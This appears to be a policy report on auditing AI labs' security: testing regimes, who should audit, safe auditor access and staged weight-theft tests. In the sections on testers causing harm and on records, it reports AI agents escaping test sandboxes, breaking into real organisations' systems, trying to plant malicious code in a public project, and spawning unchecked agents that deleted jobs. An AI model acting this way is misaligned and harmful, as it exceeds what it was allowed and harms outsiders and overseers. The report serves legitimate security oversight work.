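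The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test whether important financial firms could withstand realistic attacks. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required institutions chosen by authorities to run such tests, usually every three years.

A small group inside the bank knows about the test, but the defenders do not. This group and the authority agree on which critical functions to test. A private team researches who would attack the bank and how, and a team of testers then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. Under DORA, this attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a plan for repairs. The authority confirms only that the test met the rules, which does not mean that the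 bank is secure.

For years the Bank of England's published summaries of CBEST findings have described familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, missing software updates and staff who have more access than they need. Realistic test attacks evidently expose these problems well but don't ensure that banks fix them everywhere. TIBER-EU forbids testers to bribe or threaten employees, so its tests can't show how staff would respond if a foreign agency did.

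This is probably the best arrangement for testing a lab's defences up to SL3. The authority needs only a few people who understand the test, not a team of hackers, and it can stop the lab from choosing an easy target. For example, it could insist that the attackers try to reach the model weights through the research network rather than spend 12 weeks on the customer website.

### Cloud providers: private testers and government approval

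FedRAMP separates testing from the decision to accept the risk. In its traditional process, a cloud provider describes its defences and hires an accredited private assessor to test them. A federal agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service for its own use. Other agencies can reuse the evidence. The provider then sends regular security data and is reassessed every year. FedRAMP's High baseline, which RAND lists among its SL4 requirements, contains 410 controls.

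In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce departments, even though FedRAMP had approved Microsoft's cloud email for agencies. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. A federal review board later concluded that the breach was preventable and recommended that FedRAMP be able to order special reviews of approved services after serious incidents.

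An agency that wants to use a service has a reason to approve it. Government agencies relied so heavily on Microsoft that refusing its products would have been difficult, and they may soon depend on frontier models to a similar degree. FedRAMP is still a useful example of how many agencies can use a private firm's security assessment, but the official who accepts the risk at a lab should not be someone who is waiting to use its next model.

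### Nuclear plants: government inspectors on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a much more direct role in the security of American nuclear plants. It defines the attackers that a plant must be able to stop, approves the plant's security plan and stations inspectors permanently at the site. At least every three years, a mock attack force tries to reach and disable vital equipment while NRC staff watch. The plants pay for most of this through fees to the NRC, so they do not choose their inspector or negotiate with it as they would with a hired firm.

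Inspectors can miss problems even when they are on site. In March 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a letter alleging that guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It passed the allegation to the plant's operator, which found no evidence. A guard then filmed his colleagues asleep, and the NRC investigated properly only after a television station told it about the video in September.

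The mock attacks on nuclear plants have also had problems with independence. In 2004 the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although the company also supplied the guards at about half of the plants. Its staff could have been attacking defences run by their colleagues.

Federal rules do not require nuclear plants to add defences specifically against attacks by an enemy state. The government accepts that stopping a foreign military is its own job. No similar division of responsibility exists for AI labs, where a foreign intelligence service is one of the most likely serious attackers. Until one does, labs will have to decide how much of the defence against foreign states to take on themselves.

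### Who should do what at an AI lab

Each of these arrangements suits a different part of an audit. The table below divides the work by task, assuming the lab is in the United States.

| Task | Up to SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the attackers and the standard | Government, after consulting firms and labs | Same | Same | Nuclear plants |
| Find out who is likely to attack | Private intelligence firm, plus warnings from the FBI and CISA | NSA and FBI also brief cleared auditors | Same, with continuous updates | CBEST and TIBER-EU |
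| Check that routine controls worked all year | Attestation firm | Attestation firm | Attestation firm with cleared staff | CMMC Level 2 |
| Trace weights and algorithmic insights | AI security specialist | Same | Specialist and agency together | None |
| Attack the network | Private testers, with an official supervisor | Private testers, then an agency using state techniques | Agency leads | CBEST and TIBER-EU; CMMC Level 3 |
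| Test hardware and look for tampering | Private hardware laboratory | Government laboratory joins | Government laboratory leads | CMMC Level 3 |
| Test buildings and search for listening devices | Private specialists | Agency joins | Agency leads | Nuclear plants |
| Test how well the lab confines its AI agents | AI specialist and model evaluators | CAISI joins | CAISI and NSA join | None |
| Investigate a suspected spy | FBI | FBI | FBI | None |
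| Decide whether the lab meets the level | Lead auditor | Lead auditor, with a separate agency opinion | Government | FedRAMP |

In a simple version of this arrangement, firms would lead audits up to SL3, and agencies would join only at SL4 and SL5. This split makes sense because the best private firms could supply the elite outside team that RAND asks for at SL3, while the eight attack routes that only states can feasibly use become relevant at SL4. RAND also expects a lab to need government help at SL5.

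The rule doesn't work for warnings. A foreign intelligence service may well attack a lab that has only reached SL2, and that lab needs warnings most because it can't rely on its defences. The FBI and CISA should tell labs what they can about current threats, and the FBI has to investigate suspected spies, whatever security level a lab has reached.

If agencies waited until SL4 to get involved, they would also be too late to advise on design. Nevo proposes that defence or energy officials first study and pilot an SL5 data centre, then build full-scale facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Agencies would have to influence the network, the choice of suppliers and the building years before testing them.

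Firms remain useful even at SL5. Someone still has to check that the lab closed the accounts of employees who left last year, and using an NSA hacker for this would be expensive. It would be better for agencies to share warnings and advice from the start, join the simulated attacks at SL4, and take charge of only the hardest tests and the final decision at SL5.

At SL4, a lead auditor can't responsibly sign findings based on evidence it isn't allowed to read. Getting security clearances for a few members of the private team would help. Where an agency still can't share its evidence, the lead auditor should sign only for its own work and say that the agency gave a separate opinion. At SL5, so much of the evidence might be classified that a private firm's signature would mean little.

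Larkfield claims SL3 for part of its operation, so it wouldn't need the NSA to run a test attack. It could hire the four private teams and ask the FBI about threats to staff at its foreign office. If Larkfield wants SL4 for its next model, it should contact the agencies while it is still planning the server room.

### How much government help SL5 would take

Nevo's proposal assigns work to several agencies besides the NSA. CISA would work with the Defense Department's counterintelligence agency on screening staff with access to sensitive systems. CISA and CAISI would advise labs on controlling access to weights and insights. The Commerce Department would map the supply chains for AI hardware and software, and intelligence agencies would report on threats and speed up clearances for key lab staff. Nevo wants this work to give the United States the option of SL5 within two to three years, even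 if it does not use every measure immediately.

Most of this work helps build defences rather than audit them. An agency that does both has the same conflict as a private firm examining its own design. Nevo proposes that an NSA centre and CISA share methods for analysing labs' software, and that the NSA also help lead attacks on the finished systems. If those methods missed a class of flaw, the attackers might miss it too. Using separate teams would reduce this risk, especially if the attackers reported to someone outside the office that gave the advice.

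Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead "live-fire" exercises every quarter. The attackers would use zero-days, physical intrusion and deception against strategically important AI systems, including from an insider's account, and the lab would have to fix critical findings quickly. Testing five labs would require 20 exercises a year. If each lasted 12 weeks, the minimum for the attack phase under DORA, four or five elite teams would be busy all year. Those people would otherwise spy on foreign governments or defend American networks, so agencies might resist. One exercise a year at each lab, plus another after a major change, seems a more realistic start.

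### Whether government should do the whole audit

Khan questions whether private firms should assess labs. Schemes such as FedRAMP use private assessors because the government could not examine every cloud provider itself. Khan argues that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, since the lab would not be paying the assessor. Government assessors could also work more closely with classified evidence.

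This looks feasible. If an audit needs 15 people for four months, auditing five labs once a year would take 25 person-years of work, which is small for a national government. Even at several million dollars an audit, the five would cost well under the $100 million a year that Khan discusses for CAISI, though CAISI would have other work to pay for.

Finding those 25 people would be much harder, because they would have to understand training clusters, hardware, espionage and cloud accounts, and accept government pay. Five labs can also mean many sites, since Larkfield alone uses three data centres and two cloud partners. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. Khan's own account of CAISI's difficulties supports them on this point, and Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors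 could be reasonable if the number of models grows.

OpenAI would give most of the auditing to private organisations. Under its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan reproduces, large developers would hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with safety requirements. CAISI would certify organisations to carry out separate technical assessments and would receive the findings. Early priorities for these assessments would include the security of frontier models. OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Khan replies that few such assessors exist yet, and that CAISI would have to build the industry before relying on it.

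The blueprint also describes mandatory CAISI evaluations before a model's release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. This deadline rule would be a bad one to copy for security audits, because a lab could pass by waiting for an overworked agency to run out of time. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. For a security audit, the lab could keep operating during the extension but would have to say that nobody had yet confirmed its security level.

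Other proposals would put different bodies between the labs and the state. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act because it would license private verification organisations to judge whether labs' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. According to Tech Policy Press, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the labs and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would need firm protection from the labs' influence to be able to fail one of its own funders.

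Khan is right that the small number of labs weakens the case for creating an elaborate private industry. But private firms can already do most of an audit up to SL3, and a government team that did the whole audit itself would spend its first years recruiting. Government could start with a small permanent team that sets the scope of each audit and supervises the private firms running simulated attacks, as the authorities do at banks. If that team became good enough, it could take over more of the work.

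### Federally funded research centres as assessors

Another option is to use organisations that work for the government but are not part of it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. The candidates include centres run by the non-profit MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

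Liu objects that under the order, the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the necessary expertise would catch a mistake. The research centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the labs. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP.

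The proposal is about assessing models, but its reasoning also applies to lab security, perhaps even better. Carnegie Mellon's centre, for instance, has worked on computer security for decades. A research centre could handle the classified part of an SL4 audit and tell the lead auditor as much as it was allowed to.

The main objection is that these centres are independent of the labs but not of the government. If the Defense Department wanted a favourable report on a model it planned to use, a centre that relied on the department for most of its income could feel pressured to provide one. Congress also limits how much staff time the department can buy from its centres, so work on AI labs might displace other projects. Liu acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and resources, but reasonably considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. To reduce the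 pressure for favourable reports, another department could commission the work, and the centre could report to an oversight body as well as to its sponsor.

### Agencies that attack networks or buy the models

The NSA would be a useful auditor because it breaks into networks, but a lab might not want to give it access for the same reason. If its testers found a previously unknown flaw in software that both the lab and a foreign ministry use, the lab would need the flaw fixed, but the agency might prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying.

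In a similar case, the NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before warning the company in 2017, after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it by that May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted British hospitals, among others.

The US government has an official process for deciding whether to disclose zero-day flaws, and an agency that wants to protect American AI has good reason to fix a lab's weaknesses. But the lab shouldn't have to rely on the agency's goodwill. Their agreement should require testers to report every weakness they use against the lab, and should forbid the agency to use the audit to collect intelligence on the lab's customers. Testers should not use any zero-day the agency won't reveal. The test would then be less realistic, but the lab could repair every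 weakness it exposed.

Government agencies also buy the models, which creates a different conflict. An official who has spent months trying to obtain a model may not welcome an audit that delays it. NSPM-11 directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (April 2026) describes a Washington event where OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan, from the same month, counts government agencies among the defenders that national resilience depends on.

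A customer can be a demanding inspector. The Defense Department created CMMC, its cybersecurity certification for contractors, because it buys from them and doesn't want their secrets stolen. But the conflict of interest between buying and inspecting gets worse when the same office needs the product soon and has no alternative supplier. The people who assess a lab should therefore not work for the office that negotiates its contracts, or take part in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

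### Labs that answer to several governments

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, and the leading American labs sell their models in Europe. If the NSA led a lab's SL5 test, the report might be too secret to share with the AI Office, and some of the lab's British engineers might not be allowed to read about the weaknesses they had to fix. European officials might also wonder what else the NSA had done during the test, since documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed American spying on allied governments.

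Close allies could share more than others. Britain and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, along with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so their agencies could plausibly run a joint test. The EU as a whole is not a member, so a private audit up to SL3 may be the most detailed evidence that both the AI Office and every government involved can read. That is another reason for firms to lead audits up to that level. Each government could then add a classified opinion for its own officials.

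Banks in the EU already avoid some repeated tests, because DORA lets an authority in one member state recognise a test supervised in another. Governments could recognise each other's tests of labs in the same way if they first agreed on which attackers to consider, what to test and how qualified the testers must be. The United Nations (2025) discusses a more ambitious idea, an internationally accepted technical method for verifying developers' claims without exposing their secrets. The claims it lists are mainly about training runs, tests and the use of computing power. Verifying that no spy has reached the weights would be much harder, and rival governments would have to trust a method that some of their own agencies were trying to defeat.

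## Giving auditors access without creating a new weakness

A thief who obtained a complete audit file on Larkfield would learn where every copy of the weights is, who can reach each one and which weaknesses the lab has not fixed yet. Anyone who holds that file becomes a target, and a small audit firm is probably easier to break into than the lab. But if Larkfield shows the auditors only its written policies, they cannot check whether it follows them.

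Labs have reason to be nervous about sharing model weights. Both leaked models that RAND counted got out after their developers had given the weights to outsiders. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers. Mistral had shared its model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them reportedly leaked it, according to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish. They acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit, but they use both cases to argue for safer ways of giving auditors access.

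The fullest study of the problem is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The project drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google. The paper describes a stalemate in which labs restrict access for fear of leaks, while outside evaluators don't get the information they need to do good work.

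The study's scale of access is meant for people who evaluate models, so it needs adapting for security auditors. At the lowest level, AL1, outsiders send a model prompts and read the answers. At AL2 they see some of its internal workings, and at AL3 they get everything, including the weights and the training data. A security auditor may need to see as much of the lab's network as possible but need no access to the model. The contract should therefore specify access for each system, because a single level for all of them would give the auditor too much access to some and too little to others.

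### What security auditors need to see

Brundage and colleagues list dozens of kinds of evidence a lab could share, from system logs to casual conversations with staff. The table shows those that matter most for security, with a suggestion for providing each fairly safely.

| Evidence | What the auditors learn | A safer way to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: network diagrams and lists of systems | Which routes lead to the weights | On the lab's own screens; no copies leave |
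| Access logs | Who opened the weight store, and whether any of them had already left the company | The auditors choose the dates; the lab replaces names with codes and reveals a name when the auditors ask |
| Configurations | Whether the systems match the diagrams | An account that can read settings but not change them, with passwords and keys removed |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong before, and whether the lab fixed it | Full records on site, including reports the lab dismissed as harmless |
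| Staff | Which rules people ignore, and why | Private interviews with people the auditors choose |
| Sites | Whether guards, locks and cameras work | Escorted visits on days the auditors choose |

The table omits the weights because auditors can usually do their work without opening them. They need to know where the files are, who can read them and whether someone could take a copy out of the lab. To confirm that a file is the one the lab says it is, auditors can watch staff calculate its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The lab's tools can search for stray copies with the same hash and report only their locations. An intermediate version of the model has a different hash, so the search should also look for files with the size and format typical of weights. Simulated thefts can use a dummy file with the same size and permissions. If the auditors suspect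 that someone has tampered with a model, they may have to examine the weights, but they can do so on the lab's machines.

Auditors' access is dangerous even without the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate seven types of access against a list of risks, and consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type overall. They give access to the computing infrastructure, which security auditors need most, a high rating for both theft of the auditors' login details and access that stays open after the work has ended. They call such access the hardest to detect and revoke. They describe their ratings as indicative, and many of their real-world examples come from outside model evaluation, so the ratings are better for deciding what to protect first than for estimating how often leaks happen.

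A lab will sometimes refuse an auditor's request. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a lab withholds something without a good reason, and that an independent mediator should settle disputes quickly. A signed statement from management that nothing is wrong is a poor substitute for the logs. More access also lets auditors be more confident in their conclusions, and the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues measure that confidence.

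### What each protection stops and costs

**Reading rooms.** Volkov and colleagues suggest secure rooms like those used by intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry. Auditors hand over their phones at the door, the walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly check for devices left behind. Inside, auditors can read whatever they need, but they would struggle to take a file out. They can still leave with what they remember, which is a bigger problem for a security audit than for research on a model, because it is much easier to remember that a certain backup server has no password than to memorise terabytes of weights. The room also has to be built and maintained, and auditors work more slowly in it. Volkov and colleagues leave open whether productivity would fall by 20% or by a factor of ten.

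**Lab-owned machines.** A cheaper option is a laptop that belongs to the lab, has no working USB ports or printer connection, and does little except display the lab's systems. An auditor could photograph the screen, but one terabyte of weights would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. A network diagram fits in one photograph, so the laptop protects the weights much better than it protects the lab's other secrets. The laptop also lets the lab see what the auditors are reading and guess what they will ask next. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that keep the lab from observing or influencing the tests. Instead of sending the laptop's activity records to the security team under audit, Larkfield could send them to its board committee's staff, who would open them only if they suspected a leak.

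An audit team can divide the material so that one auditor sees the network, another the buildings and a third the staff interviews. A spy who recruits one of them then gets only part of the information. But an attack may combine a badly configured server with an unlocked door, and no member of a divided team would see both. Someone has to combine the findings, and because that person becomes the most valuable target, the lead auditor should do this work on site. Companies planning a merger use a related arrangement called a clean team, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. An audit firm with two labs as clients could likewise keep the people who have seen one lab's research network away from the other lab for a while. This gets expensive when only a handful of people have the necessary skills.

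**Background checks and clearances.** Screening can reveal a false work history, serious debts or undisclosed ties to a rival, but it does little to predict whether a foreign agency will later approach the auditor. A government clearance involves a deeper investigation but can take months, and it usually excludes foreign citizens. Export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals can see, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so a lab with an international audit team should get legal advice before sharing technical material.

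A confidentiality agreement gives an auditor a strong reason to be careful, especially if a breach could also bring professional sanctions that end the auditor's career. But a spy will ignore the agreement, and it can't retrieve a stolen file. A badly drafted agreement can also protect the lab from embarrassment, so the terms should state explicitly that auditors may report to the board, the police and, where the law provides for it, regulators.

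**Logged and expiring accounts.** Each auditor should have a personal account with a hardware key, permission to see only what the task requires, and an automatic expiry date. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for automatic expiry, and both sides responsible for monitoring and closing accounts. Of all the protections, automatic expiry probably does the most good for the inconvenience it causes. It stops someone from using a forgotten account a year later, and auditors are only occasionally locked out. It doesn't stop an auditor from misusing a valid account, though the logs may show it.

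In principle, auditors could query a lab's data and receive only the answer. For example, they could learn how many accounts opened the weight store in June after their owners had left the company, without seeing any names. OpenMined, a non-profit, has developed software called PySyft for this. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined tested it with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, using secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that hide data even from whoever runs the machine. Each side could keep its own material hidden from the other. So far the trials have covered only small systems that were not in real use.

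This approach would suit routine counts over large logs. It is less suitable for investigation, because a good auditor often notices something odd in a record while looking for something else. The answer is also reliable only if the lab supplies complete data. If Larkfield accidentally left out the logs from one data centre, the software would return a number that looked precise but was wrong.

None of these protections stops an auditor from remembering a serious weakness and telling others about it, so the lab should fix the worst weaknesses as soon as it hears of them.

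### When testers caused the harm

In 2026, several outside tests of AI models harmed or threatened people who weren't involved in the tests. These tests evaluated the models rather than the labs' defences, but they show that testers can do serious harm when they fail to secure their own work.

Irregular was the partner that built the misconfigured tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular traced breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the same issue. Irregular told the labs in late July, and they disclosed the breaches separately, with Google the last to do so. Meta called its case a "misconfiguration", according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system*.

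Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the unintended internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to a human oversight.

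Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by checking every path to the internet beforehand or by watching the logs during the tests. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

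The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular's own account added nothing to the labs' disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular maintains that fully testing a model's hacking skills requires internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. That may be right, but it is a reason for closer supervision and does not excuse opening the connection by accident.

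AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking test in July, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says several of the actions came close to causing it.

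The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on July 28. Staff then responded well, stopping every run within about an hour. But nobody had set up a way to monitor the test as it ran, and AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

A specialist company and a government institute therefore both failed, within a few months of each other, to watch closely enough while a powerful system had access to the outside world. A lab can't assume that a tester's work is secure just because the tester is an expert or a government body. Before granting access, the lab should examine the auditors' security, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for evaluators. A certificate is a reasonable start, but it may not cover the systems that will hold the lab's secrets.

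Ideally, an auditor who takes Larkfield's secrets off-site would protect them at the security level Larkfield claims for itself. Few small firms could reach SL3, so keeping the material at Larkfield is more realistic. The auditors also need to protect outsiders. Anthropic says its tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems, which kept its own secrets safe but did not protect the companies its models broke into. If auditors use AI agents in their test attacks, they will face the same risk of breaking into outsiders' systems.

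### Terms to settle before the work starts

Larkfield and its auditors should agree in writing on who secures the test environment. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular shows what can happen when each side relies on the other. One named person should be responsible for the environment, and someone from the other side should check it independently, including by trying to reach the internet from inside. Both should sign the result before work starts and repeat the check after any change. Internet access should be closed unless someone has justified it for that particular test, as AISI's new rule requires. If AI agents take part, the environment also needs monitoring that can intervene. Anthropic has built a system that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a human when the agent appears to be trying to escape.

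Liability is harder to settle. A firm that earns $1 million from an audit could not repay a lab for a stolen model that cost $200 million to train, and requiring it to would deter small specialists. The parties could cap the auditors' liability at the amount of their insurance, except for deliberate misconduct or gross negligence. Larkfield would then carry the rest of the risk, which gives it a good reason to limit what the auditors can take away. The contract should also specify who will warn and compensate outsiders if a test harms them, since they never agreed to the cap. Anthropic chose to approach its repairs as if it alone were responsible, which helps people fix things quickly but doesn't settle who will compensate an injured company.

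The lab, the auditors and any landlord or cloud partner whose systems are involved should each be able to stop the work at once, without first proving that something is wrong. Each needs a contact who can be reached at any hour, and the lab and auditors should agree to tell each other of a suspected breach within hours. A lab could abuse the right to stop work by halting a test that was about to succeed. Larkfield should therefore have to give the board committee a written reason for any stop it orders, and the auditors should be free to mention unexplained stops in their report.

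The auditors' notes deserve as much protection as the systems they describe. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that a contractor had left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's AI open to anyone, apparently without malicious consequences. A list of Larkfield's unrepaired weaknesses would be far more useful to an attacker than that guidance. The contract should require the auditors to store their notes only on Larkfield's machines and keep them out of email, personal devices and outside AI assistants.

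The notes should be kept for a time after the audit ends, because the auditors may have to defend their conclusions and an oversight body may want to check them. Larkfield could store the notes in an encrypted archive that opens only with keys from both Larkfield and the auditors, while the auditors keep a hash of the archive to detect any changes. The contract should set a date for destroying the archive and every backup, and name the two people who will do this and confirm it in writing.

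## Testing the defences

Once access is arranged, the auditors can check whether Larkfield's defences work. They start with quick tests, such as reading policies, and finish with staged thefts that take months. The quick tests show where to aim the longer ones, and sometimes make them unnecessary. For example, if Larkfield can't list who can open its weight store, the auditors already know it has lost control of access and don't need to hire hackers to show it.

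### The defences around the weights

Besides ordinary corporate security, auditors look for several defences that matter particularly for model weights and AI agents.

| Defence | What it should achieve | What the auditors check |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies | A thief has fewer places to look, and the lab has fewer to watch | Whether their own search finds copies missing from the inventory |
| Two-person approval | One dishonest or hacked employee can't open the weights alone | Whether any account, including an administrator's, can skip the second person |
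| Narrow interfaces | Researchers can use a model without being able to copy it | Whether another route to the files exists |
| Encrypted computation | People who run a machine can't read the weights it is using | Which machines receive the keys, and what they must prove first |
| Egress limits | A copy takes so long to leave that someone notices | Whether the limit covers every way out |
| Confinement of AI agents | An agent can't reach anything its task doesn't require | Whether the agent's network access and permissions match the task |
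| Monitoring of AI agents | Staff can stop a harmful action or at least discover it | How much activity the monitor sees, and how much of the harmful part it flags |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's two-person approval for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to agree. The permission expires automatically. This works only if the second person thinks about each request, so auditors should check how often approvers refuse and how quickly they answer. If a lab's approvers accepted all 900 requests in a year, most of them within ten seconds, the second approval adds very little protection.

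Narrow interfaces are practical because, as RAND points out, most uses of a model don't require full read access to its weights. A researcher comparing two models needs only their answers. An engineer rewriting the software that loads the weights may need more access, so every lab will have exceptions, and auditors should count them. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

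Encrypted computation, also called confidential computing, may cover only part of a lab's work. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company was considering studying whether it could use the technique throughout research and development. It began two other projects instead. Auditors should ask which stages the encryption covers, because a lab could protect model weights while serving customers but leave them readable during training.

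Thiergart wants labs to treat AI agents as a new kind of insider. She thinks strong containment can buy time but can't hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. The failures of 2026 involved much less capable systems. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic acknowledged relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Auditors should ask what would stop an agent if that layer failed.

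### Policies, records and settings

Reading policies and interviewing staff takes days. It shows what the lab intends to do and where staff say they do something else. For example, auditors can ask the head of security how an engineer gets emergency access to the weights at night, then ask an engineer who has done it. Interviews can't uncover a weakness nobody at the lab knows about. The findings can also be wrong if the lab coaches interviewees or if auditors accept a well-written policy as proof that people follow it.

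Auditors can sample records to check whether a control was applied in practice. If they pick 60 of Larkfield's approvals at random and find a second person's consent on every one, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all approvals lack it. This is good evidence that staff routinely follow the rule, but the sample could easily miss a theft, which may take only one improper approval. If Larkfield granted 10,000 approvals and one was improper, a sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. Software should therefore check every record for a missing consent, while people read a sample to judge whether the stated reasons make sense.

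The fault that disables a control can also disable the records that would reveal the failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's blog post about the company's report, describes such a case. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block biological misuse were off for traffic from suppliers of human feedback, which consisted of about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the exchanges it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters don't protect the model weights, but the same fault could affect a control that does. Auditors should have the lab briefly switch off a control in a safe setting and check whether anyone receives an alarm.

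Reviewing configurations and access rights takes longer, often weeks, because the auditors compare what the systems allow with the lab's policies. They get a fairly complete list of the accounts that can read the weights, the connections that can leave the network and the permissions that agents hold. But the list describes the systems on one day, and it doesn't show how an attacker might combine several settings that look harmless separately. The review also misses old systems that nobody manages any more if the lab's export omits them.

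In another incident from the same blog post, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Leftover instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of these agents, so the company learned of the problem from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A review of the instructions and permissions that agents inherit might have caught the problem beforehand.

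### Staged attacks

A penetration test usually takes a few weeks and identifies specific weaknesses, with proof that an attacker could use them. A test that finds nothing is much less conclusive, because the testers may have run out of time or never had permission to enter the research network. They can also spend most of the test trying to gain initial access. Since RAND's SL3 assumes that an attacker already has a foothold, Larkfield could give the testers an ordinary employee's account on the first day. Their report should state where they started, how long they had and what they did not try.

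In a red team exercise, the attackers can try to steal a stand-in for the weights, a file of random data with the same size, location, permissions and alarms as the real file. If the team gets it out, Larkfield loses nothing but learns that a thief might have taken the real weights the same way. If the team fails, the auditors learn which defence stopped it and when the defenders noticed.

The exercise is a poor test of the defences if the stand-in is on a less protected server, or if the monitoring software ignores it because someone labelled it as a test. As in bank tests, only a few people at Larkfield should know about the exercise, and they must be reachable at any hour. Otherwise, the defenders could mistake a real intruder for a tester, or shut down much of the company to stop a tester.

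Even if the testers fail to steal anything, attackers with more people and time might also succeed where they failed. Four testers working for 12 weeks put in about 11 person-months, whereas an OC3 team of ten criminals working for six months would put in 60. The auditors can narrow the gap by giving the testers network diagrams and source code, which outsiders would have to work out for themselves. They should disclose this help in the report, because readers might otherwise think the testers had found the route unaided.

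Insider exercises start with the access that an employee or contractor already has. They show how much one dishonest person could take and whether colleagues or software would notice. The results depend heavily on which role is tested. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its current protections aim to stop. It defines them as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An exercise that tested only other employees' roles would leave out the people with the most direct access to the weights.

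Larkfield claims SL3, which covers insiders, so it should test the roles of a researcher without access to the weights, an engineer who can request access, an administrator and a contractor. No exercise can reproduce a real spy's motives or the patience of someone who waits three years for a promotion. An exercise can also damage trust if staff believe the auditors tried to trap them, so the report should describe roles and leave out names, and only volunteers should lend the testers their accounts.

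### Buildings, hardware and suppliers

In physical tests, testers check guards, locks and cameras, and search rooms for hidden devices. A tester might arrive at the data centre without a pass to see whether anyone challenges her. The results are easy to understand but go out of date quickly, since someone could plant a microphone the day after a search finds nothing. These tests can be dangerous if a guard mistakes the tester for a burglar, so she should carry written authorisation and the phone number of someone who will be available to confirm it.

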